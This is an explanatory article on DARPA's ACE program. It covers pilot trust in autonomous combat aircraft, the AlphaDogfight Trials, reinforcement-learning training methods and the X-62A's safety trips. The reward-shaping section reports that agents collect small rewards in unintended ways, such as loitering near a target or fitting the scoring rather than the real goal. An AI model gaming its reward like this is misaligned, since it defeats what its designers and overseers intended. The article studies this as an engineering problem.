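# Trust between pilots and autonomous aircraft in air combat

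## Why the dogfight became a test of trust

Since 2019 the United States has been studying whether software can fly an aircraft in combat and whether pilots will rely on it. Much of the early work used the dogfight, air combat at ranges short enough for the pilots to see each other. The work has since moved on to uncrewed jets that fly beside a crewed fighter and take orders from its pilot, and the US Air Force now has two such jets in production. Their value in a war will depend partly on their engineering and partly on the pilot, who sometimes has only seconds to decide how much to leave to them.

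### What happens in a dogfight

A fighter's gun fires straight ahead, so a pilot has to point the aircraft at the opponent to use it. This is safest from behind, where the opponent cannot shoot back. Modern short-range missiles can hit targets well off to the side, so getting behind the opponent matters less than it once did, but it still helps. When two pilots each try to get behind the other, both turn hard, and the one who manages the turn better tends to win.

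In a level turn, an aircraft flying at speed *v*, with its wings lifting *n* times its weight, follows a circle of radius *v*²/(*g*√(*n*² − 1)), where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. At 200 meters a second and seven times its weight (pilots say "seven g"), a fighter turns in a radius of about 590 meters and completes the circle in 18 or 19 seconds. At 300 meters a second, still at seven g, it needs more than 1,300 meters and about 28 seconds. Flying slower therefore tightens the turn, until the wings can no longer produce that much lift. Hard turning also slows the aircraft, and the pilot can regain speed only with engine thrust or by diving. A pilot who loses too much speed early ends up slow and low, with few choices left. The pilot has to work all this out while weighing seven times the normal amount.

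Pilots learn to dogfight through basic fighter maneuvers, the standard turns of a one-against-one fight. US training usually starts with the easiest position, offense, in which the student begins a short way behind the instructor's aircraft and has to stay there and reach a firing position. Next, the student starts in front and has to survive. After that, the two aircraft start neutral, passing nose to nose with neither at an advantage. Fights with two or more aircraft on a side come later.

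In beyond-visual-range combat, aircraft find each other by radar and fire missiles across tens of kilometers, and the pilots may never see their opponents. Sharp turning matters less than judgment about incomplete information. Pilots have to decide whether a radar contact is hostile, whether their missile will still have enough speed when it arrives, and how long to keep closing before turning away from any missiles the opponent has fired. In a dogfight, both pilots can see most of what matters, and the fight is usually over within a few minutes, with a clear winner.

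### The case for starting with a dogfight

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, announced its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program in May 2019. DARPA's announcement, *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), argued that an agent, meaning here the software that chooses an aircraft's maneuvers, should be trained like a fighter pilot. New pilots learn air combat maneuvers as soon as they can take off, navigate and land. According to DARPA, this is because the dogfight is a "crucible" for performance and trust, whether or not they will ever fight one. If an agent can handle the basics in front of experienced pilots, those pilots have some reason to let it fly while they command a group of aircraft.

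DARPA's program page, *ACE*, describes how the work could then be divided. The human would set the overall strategy, choose and rank the targets, and decide on the weapon, while the software would handle the detailed maneuvers and tactics of each fight. DARPA had in mind the pilot's own aircraft as well as the uncrewed ones around it, so software would fly the pilot's jet while the pilot attended to the wider battle. That requires more trust than sending an empty aircraft into a fight, because a mistake puts the pilot's own life at risk.

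This grew out of a plan for a cheaper air force, which DARPA called "mosaic warfare." The military would move from small numbers of expensive crewed aircraft to a mix that included many cheaper uncrewed ones, which commanders could recombine or replace as they lost them. DARPA expected a pilot in a cockpit to direct the mix.

Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen*, a news report on the program's launch, traced the decision to keep a human pilot to the Third Offset Strategy, a 2014 Pentagon policy that combined autonomy with human oversight. Its main champion, Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work, expected people paired with machines to outfight machines alone. As evidence, the report cited freestyle chess, where mixed teams of people and computers had beaten both the best players and the best programs. That evidence is weaker now, because chess programs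 have become so strong that a human partner adds little. DARPA's division of labor, in which a person decides what to attack and with which weapons, implies a better argument for keeping the pilot.

DARPA set the program four tasks: improve how well agents fight, alone and in small teams; build and calibrate pilots' trust in them; extend both the performance and the trust to larger, mixed groups of aircraft; and build what was needed for full-scale experiments. Agents would learn in the same order as a student pilot, starting with one-on-one basic fighter maneuvers. They would fly first in simulation, then in sub-scale aircraft, and finally in full-size aircraft with instructor pilots on board to watch their behavior. An agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator in 2020, and by 2023 agents were flying a modified F-16, the X-62A, against a crewed F-16.

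In DARPA's announcement, Lieutenant Colonel Dan Javorsek, the program's manager, said the fights would become harder and more realistic only after pilots were confident that the software was trustworthy in "bounded, transparent and predictable" behavior. This condition is sensible if the pilots' confidence matches what the software can do. Otherwise, the program would move to harder fights too early or too late. The same problem applies to DARPA's stated aims of measuring, calibrating, increasing and predicting trust, because increasing trust helps only where pilots have too little of it.

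### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The vocabulary for this problem comes largely from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which reviewed research on trust between people and examined how far it applies to machines. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent (human or machine) will help achieve that person's goals in a situation "characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". By this definition, a pilot has no need to trust the software if they know exactly what it will do or lose nothing if it fails.

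Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or even as the act of handing over a task. Lee and See distinguish trust from both intention and behavior. In their model, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude toward it, and that attitude shapes an intention, which may or may not lead to behavior. Trust is the attitude, and reliance is the behavior, meaning whether someone leaves the task to the system, checks on it, or takes over. The distinction matters in a cockpit because a pilot's behavior depends on more than trust. A pilot who trusts the software may have no time to switch it on, and one who doubts it may leave it running because three other jobs are more urgent. An experimenter who records only who took the controls, and when, has measured reliance and still has to work out how much of it was due to trust.

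A system's trustworthiness is how capable it actually is, and trust is calibrated when it matches that capability. Overtrust leads to what Lee and See call misuse, which is relying on a system in situations it can't handle. Undertrust, which they call distrust, leads to disuse, which is rejecting a system that would have done the job.

Their cockpit example of overtrust is an Airbus A320 whose pilots, confident in the autopilot, did not take over even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. Their example of undertrust comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automatic controllers, but aviation has cases too. In 1983 the ground-proximity warning sounded in an Avianca Boeing 747 descending toward Madrid. The warning was correct, but the crew did not climb away, and the aircraft hit the ground short of the runway, killing 181 people. Classifying these crashes as overtrust or undertrust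 takes some inference, because the wreckage and recordings show what a crew did but give limited evidence of why. A crew that ignores a warning may distrust it or may be too sure of the aircraft's position.

Calibration can also go wrong in what Lee and See call "resolution" and "specificity." Resolution is how closely changes in trust follow changes in capability. It is low if an agent goes from poor to excellent and the pilot's trust barely changes. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions or times. A pilot whose trust has high functional specificity trusts the software to hold formation but doubts its choice of when to attack, because it is good at one and bad at the other, while a pilot whose trust has low specificity has a single level of trust in the whole aircraft. Trust that is specific in time rises and falls as conditions change what the system can do.

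According to Lee and See, people base their trust on three sorts of information: what the system has done (performance), how it works (process) and what its designers built it for (purpose). A dogfight gives pilots plenty of information about performance but much less about how the software reaches its decisions, especially when the software has learned its tactics by trial and error and no engineer wrote them down. Lee and See cite findings that trust resting on a single basis can be fragile, so any program that tries to earn pilots' trust through victories alone warrants caution.

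### The objection that dogfights are rare

An obvious complaint about ACE is that there was little reason to build and test software agents for dogfights, which hardly happen any more. Long-range missiles let a pilot attack well before the enemy aircraft is in sight, and a pilot who gets into a turning fight has often made a mistake or run out of better options.

In its 2019 announcement, DARPA acknowledged that dogfights "should be rare in the future" and said the purpose was to give pilots confidence that automation could handle a demanding fight. It chose the dogfight as a test case for practical reasons. The problem is hard because the aircraft's behavior is highly nonlinear, but the objective is clear, the outcome is measurable, and the aircraft's physical capabilities limit what either side can do. Pilots also know dogfighting well. An instructor who has flown hundreds of these fights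 can tell a good move from a lucky one, and could not judge software nearly as well on an unfamiliar task.

This answers the complaint about rarity, but it leaves the harder question of whether trust gained in dogfights should carry over to other tasks. A human student who stays calm in a turning fight will probably stay calm in a long-range one, because the same person brings the same training and sense of danger to both. But a software agent that has mastered one-against-one turning fights may have learned nothing about identifying a distant contact or saving missiles for later, and a separate program may handle those jobs. A pilot's trust should therefore have what Lee and See call high functional specificity. A string of dogfight wins should raise the pilot's trust in the agent's dogfighting and only slightly raise trust in its other abilities.

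DARPA's plan allowed for this up to a point. It made the extension to larger groups of aircraft a separate task, and according to the program's page, pilots would learn to trust the software within visual range "before progressing to beyond visual range engagements". So the dogfight was meant as a first test, with others to follow. How much passing it should count for is an empirical question, and it now matters in practice because the weapons tests of the uncrewed jets the Air Force is buying have so far been for long-range combat. Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026) reported that in the first live-fire test of one of these jets, the aircraft fired an inert AIM-120, the standard American beyond-visual-range missile, at a simulated target.

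### The aircraft that pilots will have to trust

The Air Force calls these jets collaborative combat aircraft, or CCAs. They fight uncrewed alongside crewed fighters and determine on their own how to carry out high-level orders. In June 2026 the service awarded production contracts for two designs, the FQ-42 from General Atomics, a long-established drone maker, and the FQ-44 from Anduril, a younger defense company. The prototypes first flew in August and October 2025, and Military Times calls them Vengeance and Fury.

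Published figures for the size of the fleet are easy to confuse. The U.S. Air Force plans to buy more than 150 combat-capable CCAs by the end of the decade and eventually field about 1,000, according to *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, its official announcement of the June awards. The figure of 1,000 began as a planning assumption that assigned two CCAs to each of 500 advanced fighters, according to the Congressional Research Service. In September 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink added an intermediate target. "We intend to have at least 500 of these in service by 2032," he said in a speech quoted in AVweb's *Air Force Plans 500 Autonomous Fighters By 2032*. Headlines about 1,000 autonomous aircraft by 2032 combine those 500 CCAs with 500 of a cheaper drone, the planned successor to the MQ-9 Reaper.

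| Aim | Number of CCAs | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases under the current plan | More than 150 | End of the decade |
| Aircraft in service | At least 500 | 2032 |
| Eventual fleet | About 1,000 | None given |

If purchases run close to the first figure, the fleet would have to more than triple in about two years to reach the second. MeriTalk's *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032* puts the 2027 budget request at $996.5 million to begin buying the aircraft and about $1.37 billion for further development, all of which Congress must still approve. A stopgap budget runs until December 11, 2026. Meanwhile, General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026) describes production of the FQ-42 as well under way with the company's own money. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that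 the first aircraft should enter service around the end of the decade.

The U.S. Air Force is buying the aircraft separately from the software that flies their missions, and a common, government-owned architecture is supposed to let any approved supplier's software run on either jet. Six companies are in the pool. Three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, are competing to become the main supplier for the first batch, and the Air Force plans to choose by summer 2027. It will pay the full license fee only if the software gives operators a capability that fits their needs and feedback, so pilots' opinions will affect what a supplier earns. The arrangement makes updates easier, but it also means that a jet can look the same from one month to the next and behave differently in the air. A pilot who had learned how far to trust the old software may have to learn again with the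 new version.

Pilots of the F-22, the Air Force's stealthy air-superiority fighter, will be the first in that position. In a fighter-fleet assessment quoted by FlightGlobal, the service called the F-22 the "threshold platform" for CCAs, meaning the aircraft they must work with first. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed an FQ-44 prototype in flight for the first time. The F-35 and the future F-47 are to follow. The F-22 has a single seat, so its pilot will have to fly it while directing the uncrewed jets.

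## How software learns to dogfight

Engineers train a dogfighting agent through reinforcement learning. They build a simulated fight, define a score, and let the agent fight tens of thousands of times while an algorithm adjusts it toward whatever raised the score. One of the best-documented examples is Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated tournament that DARPA held in 2019 and 2020 before the main ACE program. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent in enough detail to follow its training from start to finish.

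### Observations, controls and score

Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024) describe the general training scheme in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the simulation returns a new observation and a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It is usually a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable weights, and training changes the weights to raise the total reward the agent can expect. Later rewards normally count for less. If the reward at step *t* is *r*ₜ, the total is *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where γ, the discount factor, is slightly below 1.

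Lockheed's agent flew in JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator with a detailed model of the F-16, and acted 50 times per simulated second. Its observations included its own speed, attitude, rotation, acceleration and engine thrust, and the opponent's distance, direction, attitude and velocity. The simulator supplied exact values, with no sensor noise.

The simulated agent controlled the throttle and the aileron, elevator and rudder, which roll, pitch and yaw the aircraft. It sent its requests to a model of the F-16's flight control computer instead of moving the control surfaces directly. The F-16 is unstable by design, and *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, explains that even a human pilot only sends requests to this computer, which keeps the aircraft flyable.

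An aircraft in the simulation did damage, without firing bullets, whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away (about 150 to 900 meters) and inside a cone two degrees wide extending from the aircraft's nose. Damage per second was (3,000 − *d*)/2,500, where *d* was the distance in feet, so it rose from 0 at the far end of the cone to 1 at the near end. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or when it dropped below 1,000 feet, a floor that pilots call the hard deck. If neither happened within 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

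Learning from this score alone is very hard. Even at 3,000 feet the cone is only about 105 feet across, and an untrained agent moves its controls more or less at random. It almost never holds an opponent in the cone and often flies into the hard deck. Until a policy earns a reward, the algorithm has no basis for favoring one random policy over another.

A reward that arrives only at the end of the fight is also hard to learn from, because a full-length fight contains 15,000 decisions and a single win or loss does not show which of them mattered. Discounting makes this worse. Lockheed used a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, so at 50 steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰ of its value, or less than 1 percent. A turn that sets up a shot ten seconds later gets almost no credit for it. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026),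 a study of simulated long-range combat, attributes poor exploration and unstable training to reliance on the final outcome, although it cites an earlier team that trained long-range tactics on rewards for kills alone.

### Shaping the reward

The usual remedy is reward shaping, which means adding smaller rewards along the way. The agent might earn one for turning its nose toward the opponent or getting behind it. Shaping also lets engineers use what pilots know. At Lockheed, experts including a former pilot watched recordings of the agent's fights, and the team revised the rewards until the behavior looked right.

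The agent may learn to collect the small rewards in ways nobody wanted. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), who ran the tournament at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), warn in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that shaping is prone to encourage such unintended behavior. They add that it can also keep an agent from finding the best policy, because the designers have already specified part of the answer.

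An agent that earns points for staying near its target may score better by loitering than by intercepting it. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) trained a small drone to intercept other drones and discouraged loitering by giving larger bonuses for earlier interceptions. Their agent still developed an odd back-and-forth rudder movement, first in simulation and later in real flight.

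Another way to close the loophole is to reward only the change in some quantity. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) did this for an aircraft learning to escape. The aircraft's reward at each step was Φ(next) − Φ(now), where Φ was its distance to the enemy divided by the size of the map. If we ignore discounting, the middle terms cancel over a whole fight, leaving Φ(end) − Φ(start), so the aircraft gains nothing by weaving closer and farther away.

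Some agents do well with very little reward shaping. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) trained drones by racing them against each other with sparse rewards, then flew them in the real world. The gap between simulated and real average speed was 44.7 percent smaller than for a comparison policy. The result may not carry over to dogfighting, because racing drones do not have to keep an escaping opponent inside a two-degree cone.

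### Easier fights first, then earlier versions of itself

Engineers can also change the task instead of the reward. In curriculum learning, the agent starts with an easy version of the task and moves on to harder ones as it improves, much as student pilots start behind the instructor's aircraft. The interceptor drone's curriculum had ten stages, beginning with a slow, steady target close by, and the agent moved up each time it intercepted 75 percent of its targets. When training ended, it was in stage 8 and still below 75 percent. Lockheed's agent began against opponents that followed simple scripts, and the team added more sophisticated ones once it was winning more than half its fights. According to DeMay and colleagues, a well-designed curriculum can make reward shaping unnecessary.

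Eventually the agent beats every scripted opponent. It can then fight copies of itself, which improve as it does. But if it fights only the newest copy, it tends to forget how to beat older ones. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026) describes how this happens when each side overfits to its current opponent. Suppose that head-on attacks beat patient pursuit, patient pursuit beats diving away, and diving away beats head-on attacks. Two copies training only against each other could cycle through these tactics indefinitely without getting better overall.

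The fix is to store earlier versions of an agent and keep training against them. APL's training system, the Coliseum, worked this way. A new agent fought the stored versions, facing the stronger ones more often, until it reached a target win rate. The system then added a copy of the agent to the store and continued training.

Gavin and Bronz give each stored opponent a weight of (1 − *x*)², where *x* is the learner's score against it, from 0 to 1. A score of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.01 and a score of 0.5 gives 0.25, so the learner meets the harder opponent 25 times as often. Half of all fights are still against the newest opponent.

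An agent's earlier versions tend to fight in a similar style, so some teams also train it against other opponents. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a quarter of its racing drone's opponents from a fixed league of 20 other policies. Lockheed used thirty opponents besides self-play, some of them imitations of rival teams' agents. But all of these opponents came from simulations that the designers controlled. In a war, every opponent would be new to the agent, and *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* cautions that it is hard to predict how an agent will perform against an opponent it has never met.

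### Lockheed's selector and its three specialists

Lockheed trained three specialist policies, each with its own style of fighting, and a fourth, the selector, that decided ten times a second which of them should fly. The control-zone specialist tried to settle into the region behind the opponent where pilots believe the opponent can't shake off an attacker. The aggressive shooter went for the most damaging shots, even if they left it exposed, while the conservative shooter settled for less damaging hits to try to keep scoring from a safer position.

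The rewards use two angles throughout. The track angle measures how far the agent's nose points away from the opponent. The adverse angle measures the agent's position around the opponent, from 0 degrees directly behind it to 180 degrees directly in front.

| Reward term | Effect | Policies using it |
|---|---|---|
| Relative position | Up to +1 for pointing at the opponent from behind, −1 for being in front of it | Control zone |
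| Closure | Reward for closing in from behind, penalty for letting the opponent do so | Control zone |
| Too close | Penalty for crowding the opponent from behind, set around 800 feet | Control zone |
| Track angle | Penalty for pointing away from the opponent | Both shooters, selector |
| Own gun | Reward for holding the opponent in the gun cone | All four |
| Opponent's gun | Penalty for sitting in the opponent's gun cone | All four |
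| Hard deck | Penalty of up to 4 for flying low, starting above the actual floor | All four |

The relative-position term is (θ − 2)*S* − θ + 1, where θ is the track angle divided by 180 and *S* is a smooth switch that goes from 0 to 1 as the agent moves from behind the opponent to in front of it. Behind the opponent, *S* is close to 0 and the term is about 1 − θ, which is highest when the agent's nose is on the target. In front of the opponent, *S* is close to 1, θ nearly cancels out, and the term is about −1 wherever the agent is pointing. The formula therefore fixed in advance that the control-zone specialist would score as badly on position for a head-on attack as for being chased.

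The two shooters had no such term and learned to attack from any direction. They differed mainly in how the gun reward changed with distance. The aggressive shooter's reward roughly doubled, from 2 at 2,900 feet to 4 at 1,000 feet, while the conservative shooter's stayed at 3.

The team froze the specialists before training the selector, so that they would not change while it learned to use them. Each specialist took up to a month to train and the selector up to a week. In 300 test fights against three opponents, the first version of the combined agent won 157 and lost 105, and the version that Lockheed submitted won 191 and lost 57. The versions differed in several ways, including a third specialist and a revised reward, so the improvement cannot be attributed to any one change. Pope and colleagues also report that, against each opponent, the selector did at least as well as the best single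 specialist.

This design gives a pilot or engineer slightly more information than a single large network would. They can see which specialist is flying, but not why the selector switched to it. The agent was also sensitive to its hardware. The same network running on different graphics chips gave outputs that differed by about a millionth, and at 50 decisions a second these differences sometimes grew enough to turn a win into a loss. The team solved this by cutting the observations to six decimal places and the actions to two.

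### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA picked eight teams: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. Their methods ranged from hand-written rules to pure machine learning. APL built the simulation and a set of practice opponents of increasing difficulty.

| APL's agent | How it flew | What it stood in for |
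|---|---|---|
| Zombie | Straight and level at a fixed speed | A cruise missile |
| Rosie | Small, timed changes of height and speed | An aircraft in a simple turning fight |
| BUD FSM | Recognized the state of the fight and followed a script | A novice pilot |
| AlphaMav0 | Taught itself by self-play | An expert pilot |

The program began on September 30, 2019. In the first two trials, that November and the following January, the teams' agents fought only APL's agents. By the second trial, after about four months of work, the leading agents were flying what looked like basic fighter maneuvers. When the pandemic delayed the finals, DARPA added an online scrimmage in May 2020, where the teams' agents fought each other for the first time.

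The third trial ran from August 18 to 20, 2020, also online. The teams faced APL's agents on the first day and each other on the second, and the top four went into a knockout on the third. Each knockout match had 20 fights, with neither side starting at an advantage. Heron Systems, a small Maryland contractor, beat Aurora 17–2 in one semifinal, and Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI 13–2 in the other. Heron then won the final 16–4.

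In the final match, Heron's agent fought an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. The agent won all five fights.

The Elo system, used to rank chess players and the Coliseum's agents, can express the margin in the final as a rating lead. In its common form, a player with a lead of *D* points should win a share *p* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) of games. Solving for the lead gives *D* = 400 log₁₀(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Heron won 16 of 20, so *p* is 0.8 and the lead is 400 log₁₀ 4, or about 240 points.

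Twenty fights give only a rough estimate of Heron's lead. If the fights were independent, the 95 percent range for Heron's true win rate would be roughly 58 to 92 percent, which corresponds to a lead of 60 to 420 points. For the 5–0 result, the formula gives an infinite lead, which mostly shows that five fights are too few. If two fighters were equally good, a given one would still win 5–0 in one of every 32 matches on average. Elo also assumes that skill can be ranked on a single scale, which fails when one style beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first.

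### Why Heron's head-on attacks won

In a neutral start, the two aircraft soon meet nose to nose, and each can fire at the other. Heron's agent was aggressive and very accurate in these passes. Lockheed's agent scored 7 percent more shots in the final, but from farther away, where each did less damage. Inside about 800 feet, Lockheed's agent tended to break off and maneuver for the next pass, while Heron's continued toward its opponent.

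Under the damage formula, an agent that broke off a head-on pass at 800 feet instead of 500 would give up about 23 percent of its possible damage, although that stretch is only 12 percent of the firing distance. This assumes a straight pass at constant speed with perfect aim throughout. If both aircraft fly at 200 meters a second, the entire pass through the gun's range takes less than two seconds. Heron's agent often came out of the first exchange with only a little health left, but that was enough. When Lockheed's agent survived the exchange, it generally gained the better position afterward.

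Pope and colleagues suspect their own training was to blame. Fights between the shooter policies had been ending too quickly to provide much practice, so the team gave both aircraft ten times the normal health. With that much health, a single head-on exchange does little to decide the fight, so it makes sense to give up a shot for a better position. The agent also couldn't observe the opponent's health, so it couldn't tell when one more hit would win. The control-zone specialist's penalty for being in front of the opponent may also have contributed, although Pope and colleagues do not mention it.

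Heron's agent was better suited to the scoring system, which doesn't necessarily make it the better wingman. In the simulation, winning with almost no health left counts the same as winning undamaged, but a real aircraft that exchanges gunfire head-on may be shot down. Lockheed's team argued that its more cautious agent might make a trustworthy wingman where self-preservation mattered most. The team had an obvious interest in making that argument, but it is reasonable.

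Against Heron, Banger used tactics much like standard F-16 maneuvers and lost the first four fights in the opening passes. In the fifth, Banger survived longer by turning sharply out of the plane of the fight, but still lost. Lockheed's agent also won 5–0 against a graduate of the weapons course, taking shots from the front and side and exploiting mistakes in position. So Heron's style does not fully explain the human defeat.

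### How far the human match can be trusted

The agents received the opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, even when it was behind them. A pilot in a real fight has to twist around to look and estimate all of this by eye. DeMay and colleagues list this perfect information among the unrealistic features of the trials.

APL tried to make the contest fairer. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset that displayed the opponent's range, closing speed and health, with an icon pointing toward the opponent when it was out of view and a red flash when it was scoring hits. This was more information than a real cockpit would provide, but Banger still had to read and interpret it, while the agent received the same facts as numbers 50 times a second. Banger also felt none of the forces of flight, which avoided the strain of a seven-g turn but removed the physical sensations pilots use to judge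 how hard they are turning. It is unclear whether the setup helped or hurt Banger overall.

The trials also left out some of the rules pilots practice under. In peacetime training, US fighter pilots normally stay at least 500 feet apart and do not take gun shots from nearly head-on, because a small misjudgment could kill both of them. The trials kept a hard deck, but the damage formula treated shots from the front and from behind the same way, and the agents risked nothing by flying straight at an opponent. Banger therefore faced a tactic that normal training rules out. The result still has some value because those rules would not apply in a war, but it might have been different if both sides had needed to avoid a collision.

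DARPA had asked whether software could learn to dogfight at all, and the trials showed that it could. They gave pilots much less reason to trust the software in an aircraft that has to find the enemy with its own sensors.

### Research since the trials

In their 2024 survey, Gorton and colleagues urged researchers to work more on beyond-visual-range combat and on teams of aircraft. Much of the newer work adds aircraft or weapons, and almost all of it is still done in simulation.

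The most substantial recent study of learned dogfighting, by Selmonaj and colleagues, extends the hierarchical idea to teams. A commander policy selects whether each aircraft attacks, engages or defends, and a specialist policy flies it. The aircraft are simulated F-16s and the older, slower A-4s. Commanders trained in three-against-three fights won 83 percent of ten-against-ten fights and lost 11 percent, while agents without the hierarchy won none.

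That comparison somewhat favors the hierarchy, because the losing agents also trained without the curriculum and the varied practice opponents, and the study did not test these separately. The enemy teams used the same specialists as the winners. The gun was also easier to score with than the AlphaDogfight gun, which reached about 900 meters. It had a range of 3.5 kilometers, a cone eight degrees wide and an 80 percent chance of a kill at every simulation step. The results are therefore better evidence of coordination than of marksmanship, and none of these agents has flown a real aircraft.

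*Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026) gives a simulated F-16 a gun, five short-range missiles and five countermeasures. The agent has to decide when to use the missiles and countermeasures while it maneuvers, which the AlphaDogfight agents never had to do.

The recent agents tested in real flight controlled small drones and chased a target that could not shoot back. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent trained in simulation flew a real quadcopter, without retuning, against a simulated opponent in a hall eight meters square. Cameras reported the drone's position 200 times a second, so the agent still had nearly perfect information.

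Van Hamersveld and colleagues built an interceptor that found its target with only one camera, mounted in its nose. It was a fixed-wing drone weighing just under three kilograms. In simulation, it intercepted 78 percent of fast-maneuvering targets, compared with 54 and 62 percent for two conventional guidance methods.

In flight tests in the Netherlands, the drone hit a stationary virtual target in five of six attempts and a moving one in four of eight. By the team's count, it succeeded in three of six attempts against a real drone whose operator was trying to evade it. In one of the failures, the camera system locked on to a bird or another aircraft, which the people on the ground also mistook for the target.

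Even the three successes need some interpretation. The pilots took over at the last moment to prevent a collision, and the team estimated from the video that the closest distances were about 3, 6 and 8 meters. In simulation, an interception had meant coming within 3 meters. The team thinks the drone probably came closer than the images suggest in two cases, but nobody can check because the target's flight log was corrupted.

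Results from a three-kilogram drone are weak evidence of how a fighter would perform. As of May 2025, according to Search, the X-62A was the only high-performance aircraft that had demonstrated autonomous air combat in live flight. Its agents did not have to find the opponent themselves, because the other aircraft sent them its position and movements.

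## From simulation to a real fighter

After the AlphaDogfight Trials, DARPA planned to move its agents from simulated team fights to small drones and then to full-size jets. But it skipped the drones, and in September 2023 its agents flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16.

### Team fights and a skipped stage

The first scrimmage after the trials took place in February 2021. According to Johns Hopkins APL, which hosted it, two friendly F-16s fought a single enemy, with a gun and a missile for longer shots. Agents that had only fought alone now had to work with a partner and choose between weapons. APL was also adding safety considerations to its simulation because the next fights were due to take place in actual flight.

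DARPA wanted to use the small drones to test whether tactics learned in a simulator would still work outside it. In TWZ's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights*, Javorsek called this transition "a critical test for most AI algorithms" and expected the drones to fly in late 2021. In the next phase, an AI agent was to fly an L-39, a full-size jet trainer, against real opponents in late 2023 and 2024.

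The drone dogfights did not happen. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, by then the program's manager, said that ACE had skipped the sub-scale phase and gone straight to a full-size aircraft, saving a year or more. Some small aircraft probably did fly, though. In 2021 Johns Hopkins APL was putting algorithms from the simulator onto its own sub-scale aircraft to reduce the risk of later flights, and it lists live sub-scale aircraft among what it developed for ACE.

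By skipping the small-drone stage, DARPA gave up a chance to make mistakes in inexpensive aircraft with nobody on board, but it may not have lost much else. *Search* argues that small drones differ so much from fighters in speed and maneuverability that conclusions from simulating them are unlikely to apply to fighters, and tests with real drones would raise the same doubt.

### How an agent flies the X-62A

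DARPA could skip the drones because the Air Force Test Pilot School already had an F-16 unusually well suited to testing risky software. The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. When it imitates a heavy transport, for example, the pilot moves the stick as usual and a computer makes the jet respond as the transport would. It has flown since the 1990s. An upgrade completed in 2022 added computing power and let an agent supply the commands instead of the pilot.

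Several layers of software separate the agent from the control surfaces. APL's program, ADOM, connects the various developers' agents to the aircraft. Another layer, Lockheed Martin's System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS), passes information about the aircraft's state to outside software and translates the commands that come back. In their own tests on the X-62A, described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used a program that requested a roll rate and a g-load. SACS converted the g-load into a pitch rate, and lower layers worked out how far to move the elevator, ailerons and rudder. ACE's agents instead used the equivalent of a pilot's stick, rudder and throttle.

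Que Harris, Lockheed's lead flight controls engineer for the aircraft, calls this arrangement a "sandbox for autonomy" in TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* (2024). An agent can send commands to the real jet as if to a simulated one, so developers do not have to rebuild the agent for flight.

A safety pilot on board can switch the agent off at any time, and the aircraft can also do so on its own. Its "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, and the Air Force Research Laboratory says that crossing one can automatically disengage the system through which the agent flies the aircraft. The trips date from the late 1990s and the 2022 upgrade left them unchanged, so they do not depend on the learned software they guard against. They are cruder than run-time assurance, which corrects an unsafe command and can let the agent keep flying.

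Colonel James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, said in Airman Magazine's *The AI Test Force* that these boundaries meant the aircraft and crew were "never really at risk," even if immature software performed poorly. That is plausible for an aircraft alone at a safe height, but harder to accept in a dogfight, where disconnecting the agent does not remove the risk of hitting the other aircraft.

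### December 2022: opponents that existed only in software

The first flights tested whether an agent could control a real fighter and stay inside its assigned airspace. The opponents were simulated, so the fighter could not collide with them. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flights between December 1 and 16, 2022, shared between two programs. ACE's agents flew close-range dogfights, while the laboratory's own program, Autonomous Air Combat Operations, flew one-on-one fights beyond visual range.

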